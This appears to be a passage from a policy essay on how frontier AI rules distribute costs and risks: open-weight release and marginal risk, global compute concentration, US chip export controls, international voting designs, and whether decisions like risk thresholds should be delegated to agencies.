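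By mid-October the government had neither banned commercial use nor put the developers on the Entity List over the alleged copying, according to Zhou. Zhipu was already on the list. Congress was working on narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would do much the same at the Pentagon and also cover models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones. An American start-up that had retrained a Chinese model would have to rebuild its product or give up those customers. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

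A wider ban would be hard to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects law-abiding American companies to lose access while criminals abroad download the weights. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. He opposes a general ban on open models but would forbid any model, open or closed, that failed a safety assessment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is much more sceptical of restrictions, but it also focuses on the companies that provide access. Controls on hosts would reach most businesses but would do less about a small model on a laptop or an attacker with servers in another country, which is why MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

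### Whether the extra burden is fair

People who defend the unequal burden think it reflects a real difference in risk. They argue that an open developer chooses to release weights that it can't recall, and that other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. On this view, a rule that is harder on open developers is no more unfair than one that is harder on polluters.

Opponents reply that regulators should look at marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and existing tools:

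marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into a bank. With ordinary hacking tools and closed models, 20 succeed. After a developer releases the weights of a new model, 26 succeed. The release adds 6 break-ins a year, which is its marginal risk. A regulator that blamed the model for all 26 would estimate the benefit of banning it at more than four times the true figure. Open models may also help banks find and fix weaknesses. If that prevented 8 break-ins a year, the release would prevent more break-ins than it caused.

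The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. If closed developers improved their safeguards so that only 5 people could succeed without the open model, the marginal risk of the same release would rise from 6 to 21. If a Chinese company had already published an equally good model, the marginal risk might fall to zero. Each developer could then excuse its own release by pointing to someone else's. Small increases also add up. Ten releases that each allow 3 more break-ins than the last look harmless one at a time, but together they allow 30 more.

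California's law doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's model. This prevents the ten small steps, but it also means that a developer may have to plan for a danger that its own restraint would not reduce.

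Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and give them the same hacking task in a sealed network. The first group would have ordinary tools, the second would also have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would have the ordinary tools and an open model with its safeguards stripped. If the third group did no better than the second, there would be little reason to burden open developers more because of hacking risk. If it did much better, regulators would have good grounds for testing the stripped version before release. Results might differ between hacking and biology, so each would need its own experiment.

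Records of real attacks would also help if investigators noted more than the name of the model. The South Korean break-ins count fully against open release only if the attacker couldn't have carried them out with older tools or a closed model. The public reports that the committees cite don't establish whether that was the case.

It would also be useful to know how quickly defenders act. If open models trail closed ones by five months in hacking ability, banks that can use the closed models have about five months to find and fix their security flaws before attackers get the same help. That delay prevents most of the harm where fixes take a few weeks, but a hospital that replaces its software every ten years would still be exposed when the weights were released.

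## Countries with and without large-scale compute

The benefits and burdens of frontier AI rules also differ between countries. A developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and most of these chips are in the United States. American rules on chips and models therefore affect billions of people who can't vote in American elections.

### Where the compute is

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps AI compute by counting cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres whose computing power anyone can rent. It uses data from October 2023 to sort countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training AI models, the "Compute South" has older chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert", which includes most countries, has no AI chips for rent. The researchers think this matters for regulation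 because a government can inspect data centres on its own territory and set conditions for their use, but has trouble enforcing its laws on data centres abroad.

A 2025 count across nine cloud companies found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of those countries had hardware for training. The EU had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

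Counting regions makes the world look more equal than it is, because a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with 100,000 new ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a popular Nvidia chip. If Epoch AI's shares apply to that total, the United States has one H100-equivalent for every 28 people, and the world outside the United States and China has one for every 2,100.

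Frontier developers are even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by Poleg. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates from 775 data centre projects that American companies operate 48 per cent of projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. A country can therefore host a large data centre whose operator has to obey American law.

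### How a rule's costs cross a border

Export controls limit how many chips foreign buyers can get. The United States can control even chips made in a Taiwanese factory, because its rules apply to foreign products that depend on American technology. Foreign buyers face delays or lose projects, and American chip makers lose sales. American buyers may gain if the chips that foreigners can't buy become easier to get at home.

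A government can also decide which models foreigners may use. After the US order of June 2026 cut off access to two Anthropic models, the European AI Forum complained that Europeans had "no right of appeal" and no veto. Within days, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, was discussing a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

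The EU affects developers elsewhere through the size of its market. Suppose a safety law costs a developer $10 million a year to follow. A developer that earns $500 million a year in the EU will comply. If Kenya passes the same law and the developer earns only $3 million a year there, it will probably leave. A developer that sells one model worldwide may also apply the EU's safety tests everywhere. Kenyans could then benefit from European rules they had no part in writing, and could pay for some of them.

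An international cap on training can preserve the existing ranking of countries. Suppose country A has 10 million chips, country B has 100,000 and country C has none, and a treaty limits every training run to 10^27 FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, A can train the best permitted model in three days and B in about nine and a half months. Both then have equally good models, but A can run a hundred times as many copies. C still can't train such a model. A treaty that also stopped countries from adding chips would make these differences permanent.

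### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to ration chips. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and it divided the world outside the United States into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the UK | No national limit |
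| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya | About 50,000 H100s per country over 2025–2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

A limit of 50,000 H100s would not have kept a middle-tier country out of frontier AI in 2025. If all the chips were in one place and each ran at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. But the limit covered three years of purchases by a whole country, and the largest developers were planning much bigger clusters.

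The exceptions mattered as much as the limit. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using the national quota. That was enough for a university but not for a frontier developer, which would need almost five years to reach 10^26 FLOP with 1,700 chips. A middle-tier company could buy far more if it met American security standards. Large cloud companies from the United States and the top tier could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in the United States or the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

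The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It left open weights alone.

No country in Africa or South America was in the top tier. The rule also split the EU, with ten member states in the top tier and 17 below it. The European Commission and the Polish government objected, as did Nvidia, which stood to lose sales. The rule's defenders argued that chips sent to countries with light enforcement could end up in China, and that the United States should keep the largest data centres where it could protect them. Officials could have pursued both security aims by drawing the tiers differently, and a move from the middle tier to the top would have been worth a great deal to Poland.

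According to the risk-data company Kharon, the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, and called its requirements "burdensome". At first it announced only that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

### What replaced it

The United States now has several narrower controls instead of one worldwide system. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. In exchange, the US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. How Nvidia and its Chinese customers share that cost depends on whether Nvidia can raise its price.

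Officials also considered returning to a global system. A draft leaked in March 2026 would have based the requirements on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The government withdrew the draft about a week later (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

A new rule then took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that rents computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold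 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The government wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export ban through other countries, and there is good reason to think they do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

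Chip export rules can also hurt buyers who follow them. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was going over the details with US officials.

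The rule treats companies in the same country differently depending on their nationality. A Malaysian cloud company in Johor needs a licence for its chips, but a qualifying American company there doesn't if the seller reports the transaction. This exemption moves business from Malaysian companies to American ones. American companies may be easier for American officials to supervise, but officials could instead have exempted companies of any nationality that passed an inspection.

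### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The best-known treaty that treats countries unequally for the sake of safety is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and help in developing it, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. An AI treaty on the same lines might look like this:

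| Nuclear treaty | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Five countries keep their weapons | Countries with frontier developers keep training the largest models |
| The others give up nuclear weapons | The others agree not to train models above a compute threshold |
| Inspectors visit nuclear sites | Inspectors visit data centres |
| Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Guaranteed access to frontier models, and chips for ordinary uses |
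| The five negotiate towards disarmament | Leading countries accept limits on their own models |

The nuclear bargain has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The five nuclear states the treaty recognizes have kept their promise to pursue disarmament less well, since all of them still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later. That promise became harder to enforce in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely and the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire.

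The comparison with nuclear power only partly fits AI. A nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb, so a supplier can share the peaceful technology and monitor the fuel. But a frontier model that helps a hospital design a drug may also help someone design a toxin. The leading countries could reduce that risk by offering access over the internet and keeping the model weights to themselves, but then they could cut off access whenever they liked. A promise of access would be much more reliable if an outside body had to approve any suspension.

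The threshold is also a problem because algorithms improve, so a given level of AI capability needs less and less compute. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, stays about the same. A treaty that banned other countries from training above 10^26 FLOP would have to keep lowering the limit to block equally capable models. Each cut would rule out more ordinary research in the countries that had signed.

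Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain anything like a full bargain. The Diffusion Rule contained a partial one, since a middle-tier government could double its country's quota by making a security agreement with Washington. But the United States wrote the terms alone and accepted no limit on its own models. The G7's trusted partners would get access to models only if they were on the list. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. That effort could lead to limits on the leaders, but the statement offers nothing to countries without compute.

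### What other countries have asked for

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* when the office of the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published it on 21 September. The total was 21 countries a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and 26 by 25 September (Perspektif, 2026, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*). The early signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

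The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. They say this should happen "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

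The call is for every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These would help a country such as Kenya judge whether a model was safe, but they wouldn't give Kenyans the model or the chips to run it. The call also offers the United States and China nothing specific in return for signing, and it is closer to an opening position than to a treaty.

Some countries would rather have their own compute. According to a memo presented by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can use foreign frontier models and accept that another government may withhold them, or use less AI and risk falling behind permanently. The memo recommends pooling chips, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership to build competitive models.

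In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by November 2026 it had raised the number to seven. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, seven centres would add 1.75 million H100-equivalents, or 10 per cent of the world total in Stanford HAI's figures. But that total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and after two more years at that rate the same centres would amount to less than 1 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute, including private data centres, at around 5 per cent in 2031. Europe could train frontier models with that, but it would still depend on other countries for most of its chips.

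### Which voters?

Step 1 of the argument against delegation is that bodies voters can remove should make large distributive choices. The November chip rule meets that standard fairly well in the United States. Its official author is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, but BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which answer to an elected president. Congress could also overturn it. But this accountability doesn't help a worker at a Malaysian data centre, who can't vote for the president or Congress.

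Moving the decision to Congress would make it more democratic only for Americans, and Malaysians might have less chance to be heard. The Commerce Department is accepting public comments on the rule for 60 days, including from foreign companies, while Congress can pass a law without consulting foreigners.

Many political theorists think that everyone seriously affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied strictly, this principle would require an elected world legislature, which doesn't exist. The European Parliament shows that voters in 27 countries can elect a common legislature, but it took decades to gain its powers and has no authority outside the EU. For now, there are three more realistic ways to make a worldwide rule.

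Under national ratification, a treaty binds a country only if that country agrees to it, normally after a vote in its legislature. This fits step 1 best, because no country's voters have to obey a rule that their representatives rejected. But a treaty can still hurt a country that rejects it. If the United States and China agreed on a cap and refused to sell chips to anyone outside the treaty, Malaysia's parliament could vote no, but Malaysian companies would then be short of chips. And if either the United States or China refused to ratify, a global cap would be close to useless.

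In July 2026, all UN members met to discuss AI governance in a dedicated meeting for the first time, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. A body that voted this way would give Kenya as much formal power as the United States, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Unelected governments would cast many of the votes. The two countries with 82 per cent of the compute would have two votes out of 193, so they would probably refuse to be bound by the body's decisions.

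Weighted voting tries to avoid this, but someone has to choose the weights.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| AI compute | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Half population, half compute | 38% | 13.5% | 48.5% |

If votes were allocated by compute, the United States could pass any measure on its own. Even under the mixed formula, the United States and China together could still outvote everyone else. The International Monetary Fund has a similar problem. It weights votes mainly by economic size, and the United States holds about 16.5 per cent, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85 per cent.

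A double majority would better protect both the countries that have large-scale compute and those that don't. The Council of the EU already uses one for most laws, which need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. A world body could require the support of a majority of states that together hold a majority of compute. Neither the United States nor the poorer countries could then impose a rule on the other. But deadlock would leave things as they are, which is easier to accept for the countries that already have the chips.

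How well these arrangements satisfy step 1 depends on why one accepts it. Someone who thinks governments need consent before they take people's money should prefer ratification. Someone who cares most about removing bad decision-makers will be disappointed by all three, because Kenyans can replace their own delegate but not the majority that outvoted her. Compensation may be the easiest of the three reasons to satisfy, since a treaty can promise chips, model access or money to the countries that lose.

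The usual objection to unelected bodies is also weaker for international rules. Within a country, an elected legislature could decide instead of an independent agency, but the alternative to an international agency may be a decision by the US or Chinese government. An international agency with Kenyan members would be more accountable to Kenyans than either government.

### Whether everyone gains from preventing a catastrophe

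Supporters of strict international rules can reply that countries without compute aren't the losers, because an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the borders of the country that trained the model. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Poorer countries may have even more to gain from prevention if they have weaker hospitals and less money for recovery.

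Malaysians can't vote on an American export control or on whether an American company trains a dangerous model. A worldwide cap burdens them without their consent, but having no rule also exposes them, without their consent, to the risk that the cap would reduce.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a country $500 billion, and a global cap would cut the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The cap would be worth $2.5 billion a year to that country. If it also cost the country $1 billion a year in slower growth, the country would still be $1.5 billion a year better off. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a government that put the reduction at 0.1 percentage points would expect to lose $0.5 billion a year. But if the risk is anywhere near as large as many AI researchers fear, the argument for a cap is strong, and a country could reasonably accept one that left it economically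 behind other countries.

Countries that all gain from the cap would still disagree about which version to choose, because different versions can share the gain differently. A second version might prevent just as many catastrophes but guarantee the country access to frontier models, which would reduce its cost from $1 billion to $200 million. The country would then be $2.3 billion better off instead of $1.5 billion. Both versions are better than no cap, just as both ways of charging for the tanneries' shared treatment plant are better than no plant.

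A country that gains from either version also has little power to hold out for the better one, because it would hurt itself by carrying out a threat to wreck the agreement. It has more bargaining power if the leading countries need something from it, such as access for inspectors or a promise not to host developers trying to escape the cap. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which have data centres, could ask for a lot in return, while a country in the Compute Desert has much less to offer.

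## Whether frontier AI rules are distributive choices

A frontier AI law settles many separate matters, from how much danger the public must accept to which software the testers run. Some of these decisions could move billions of dollars between groups, while others barely affect anyone, so step 2 of the argument against delegation may be true of some parts of a law but not others. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is a useful example because its text shows which decisions Congress would make and which it would leave to others.

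### Decisions that move money or risk

The biggest decision is how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Whoever sets such a limit for AI must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much developers should spend on reducing risk, and whether it is worse to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

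Regulators in other fields have made these judgments very differently. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of one in a million was acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while one in a billion was unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but engineering alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A loose limit for AI would leave more risk with people who may never use the model, and a strict one would cost developers sales and make customers wait. None of these groups would normally get compensation.

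The FRONTIER Act would require developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. California's law uses the same figures, according to Counsel Stack. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't explain how to compare deaths with benefits, or whether it matters who gets which. A model could pass because it would make customers and shareholders $20 billion richer, even if strangers bore the risk. This is the Kaldor-Hicks standard. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they met the bill's standard. Congress would therefore leave the most important distributive choice in the bill to private organisations and the official who licenses them.

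Another choice is which developers to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four approaches, based on the company, the resources it uses, the properties of its models or their effect on the public. Suppose two companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years a start-up has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million in total, while an advertising company has spent $300 million on AI and earned $600 million a year. The state laws put their heaviest duties on the advertising company but not the start-up, because those duties depend on annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would do the opposite, because its "large" tier covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years.

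Congress would set these thresholds, and the under secretary in charge could raise them but not lower them. The under secretary could therefore release developers from the duties, but only Congress could extend the duties to efficient models below the compute threshold. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would let a cabinet secretary set its thresholds.

Lawmakers or officials also have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which are dangerous. A strict pass mark blocks all five, along with 20 safe ones. A lenient pass mark blocks only two safe models but lets two dangerous ones through. Testers can estimate these numbers, but they can't use their expertise to decide whether releasing two dangerous models is worse than blocking 18 more safe ones.

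The burden of proof also affects who loses when a model's safety is uncertain. Under a licensing law, the developer has to show that its model is safe, and the model stays off the market until it does. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, and even a final order would expire after 90 days without a new finding. A model whose safety was uncertain would therefore usually stay in use, and the public would bear the risk.

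Rules on open weights can amount to a ban if they require developers to control copies they no longer hold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls the decision whether to allow open release at the frontier "a difficult matter of both technocracy and politics". Experts can measure how much risk a release adds, but their measurements can't settle whether avoiding that risk justifies higher costs for every start-up that relies on free models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies a mathematical model with two companies, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI. A rule that encourages openness leaves both better off under some assumptions, but under others, demanding more openness helps the specialist at the developer's expense.

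The conflict over who pays for testing is simpler, because a test gives the same protection whether developers or taxpayers pay for it. The sums are small so far. The FRONTIER Act would make developers pay their auditors and verifiers. Senate negotiators disagree about who should run the tests, according to Stan. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. If government scientists ran the tests, taxpayers would pay unless the law charged developers a fee.

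No frontier law limits the number of permits, but a future one might. If Congress allowed four training runs a year above 10^27 FLOP and seven companies each wanted one, it would have to choose whether to allocate them by past record, lottery or auction, as a fisheries agency does when there are too many boats. An auction would favour the richest companies, though Congress could use the money to compensate the others. The nearest real example is the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed chips by country.

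### Decisions that are mainly technical

Choosing between two equally accurate safety tests is usually as minor as choosing between the two milk tests, so experts can do it. Experts need more supervision if a test favors some developers over others, as a limit on loss per token would.

The EU's experience shows how a technical task can come to involve political choices. The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its requirements to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* reports that over half the members of the joint committee responsible represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. It accepts that legislatures may delegate to technical experts, but objects to how little the public can see or influence the committee's work. *European standardization in flux* describes a dilemma for the EU, which has good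 reasons to delegate the detailed rules but needs to control them because they are politically charged. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses such as hiring. A committee that wrote standards for frontier models could have the same problem if its test also determined how safe a model had to be.

An official's decision on whether a model passes can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its developer, but it isn't a distributive choice if the standard is clear, because the official only has to find out whether the model meets it. Moving that decision to Congress would probably make it worse, since members could favour companies in their own districts. If the law instead requires only that a model be "reasonably safe", the official decides how much risk the public must accept, one model at a time.

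The table applies the four tests to all eight decisions and uses the FRONTIER Act to show what a statute might leave open.

| Decision | Size of transfer | Similar protection with different losers? | Compensation? | Left open by the FRONTIER Act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Very large | Disputed | No | Mostly | Distributive |
| Which developers to cover | Large for small companies | Yes | No | Partly | Distributive |
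| How much evidence is enough | Large | Partly | No | Mostly | Distributive |
| How to treat open weights | Large | Disputed | No | Partly | Distributive |
| Who pays for testing | Small so far | Yes | No | No | Distributive but minor |
| Whether to limit permits | Very large | Yes | Possible with an auction | No limit proposed | Distributive |
| Which test method to use | Usually small | Rarely | No | Yes | Mainly technical |
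| Whether one model passes | Large for its developer | No, if the standard is clear | No | Only the finding | Mainly technical |

Step 2 is therefore true of most decisions that shape a frontier law, but not of most of the work that follows. A regulator might reconsider the coverage thresholds every two years but choose tests and judge models every week.

### Erman and Furendal on legitimacy

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024) that good results don't make AI governance legitimate unless it also meets a democratic minimum. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they add that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone.

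Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, distinguish "authorized" bodies from "mandated" ones. An authorized body, such as a parliament, gets its power directly from citizens and sets the aims of AI policy. A mandated body gets its power from an authorized one and works out detailed policies and handles individual cases. Both can be legitimate if a "chain of legitimacy" connects them to the people they affect. The EU's AI Act has such a chain, but Microsoft's internal AI principles don't, even though they resemble the EU's.

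This view is more permissive than step 1. Voters can't remove the members of an independent agency, but the agency still has a chain if an elected legislature created it. A chain doesn't guarantee that the legislature made the important choices, since it could pass a law that required only "safe AI" and leave the rest to officials. Erman and Furendal also describe the decisions of mandated bodies as non-coercive, which doesn't fit an agency that can fine a developer or suspend its model.

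In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that AI companies have useful expertise and can support values such as transparency. But nobody has authorised these companies to decide for other people, so inviting them to help write the rules doesn't make the rules more democratic. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they conclude that legitimate governance needs robust legal frameworks.

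Other scholars disagree about how directly the public should take part. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) recommends settling value judgments through public debate and democratic politics before giving tasks to regulators or standards bodies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that rules should come from institutions that people already recognise, which can include professional bodies with public duties. The political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for more citizen input, including on AI's distributive effects, whereas Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation. Step 1 is compatible with either view because it requires only that voters can remove the people who decide.

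### The benefit of preventing a catastrophe

Someone could reject step 2 because preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone. A developer earns the profits from a risky release but bears only a small part of the harm if the model helps someone start a pandemic. A rule that prevents the release corrects this market failure and protects people whether or not they helped pay for it. Under Majone's theory, an expert agency should make such rules.

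But people disagree widely about the size of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave much higher figures. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent, although people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

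Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth and cost each person $50 a year in higher prices and delayed products. Everyone agrees the catastrophe would be as bad for them as losing $1 million. Someone who puts the current chance at one in 1,000 expects a benefit of $100 a year (0.1 × 0.001 × $1 million) and would support the rule. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 expects a benefit of $10 and would oppose it. Majone's appeal to unanimous consent therefore fails, even though both people want to avoid the same catastrophe.

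When evidence can settle a factual disagreement, as it often can for a food additive, defenders of expert agencies have a good argument for asking experts rather than voters. But experts disagree about the dangers of frontier AI, and there have been no comparable disasters to learn from. Officials who act before the evidence improves have to choose whether they would rather risk making the rules too strict or too lax.

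Even if everyone agreed about the risk, a rule would burden some people more than others. A delay in AI research might deprive a seriously ill person of a treatment, while a healthy person would lose little. Developers would still argue over which of them the law should cover. The public benefit is a strong reason to have a rule, but several different rules might provide it.

The objection is strongest when the regulator's job is narrow. Ball worries that a general AI regulator would attract lobbying from professions that compete with AI, such as lawyers, who might ask for a rule requiring a licensed human to check an AI system's work. He thinks weighing such interests against the public's is a political task that belongs to legislatures. An agency that could act only on catastrophic risks would have fewer of these disputes to settle.

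### Drug approval and nuclear licensing

Legislatures already let agencies make decisions that can ruin a company. A refusal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can destroy most of a small drug company's value, yet few people want Congress to vote on each drug. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) suggests the FDA as a possible model for an AI regulator.

Congress settled many questions about drug approval before it left the remaining decisions to the FDA. Every new drug needs approval, whatever the size of the company. Since 1962 companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and they pay for the studies themselves. Congress has also provided for application fees, a waiver for some small businesses and a period of protection from generic competitors. It sets no limit on the number of approved drugs. It left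 the FDA to decide which side effects are acceptable for which benefits. Delegating that decision is easier to defend for drugs than for frontier AI, because the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit.

Nuclear power is a harder case for step 1. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and an independent commission decides what is adequate. Koessler and colleagues report that when the commission considered numerical safety goals in 1983, it compared nuclear power with coal and consulted the public. Congress made some related choices itself. It limited the industry's liability for accidents in 1957, and in 2024 it told the commission to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. But for decades unelected officials decided how much nuclear risk the public should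 accept. A supporter of step 1 must argue either that Congress delegated too much or that its power to intervene was enough.

A frontier AI statute could settle the same financial matters as the drug and nuclear laws. The FRONTIER Act already specifies the harm, the developers it covers and who pays for the tests. The required evidence is harder to specify. Researchers can test a drug against a placebo, but they can't run a trial of a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail, whereas the danger from an AI model may depend on what a hostile person does with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that methods for judging a model's overall risk are still underdeveloped.

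Congress could still choose the level of risk without designing the tests. Officials could present several limits, such as a one-in-10,000 or a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, with the estimated cost of each. Congress would vote, and the agency would turn the chosen limit into tests. The risk estimates would be rough, and developers would have a reason to understate their own. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them until the estimates improve. A vote would at least show which risks elected politicians were willing to defend.

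### The effects of having no rule

Having no rule also creates losers, because outsiders then bear the risk. Comparing each rule with having no rule can hide this. Ball gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law acts only against the agents' users, the police have to investigate every case, while the developer may owe nothing. He thinks it is "fundamentally unjust" to leave that whole burden to the government and therefore to taxpayers.

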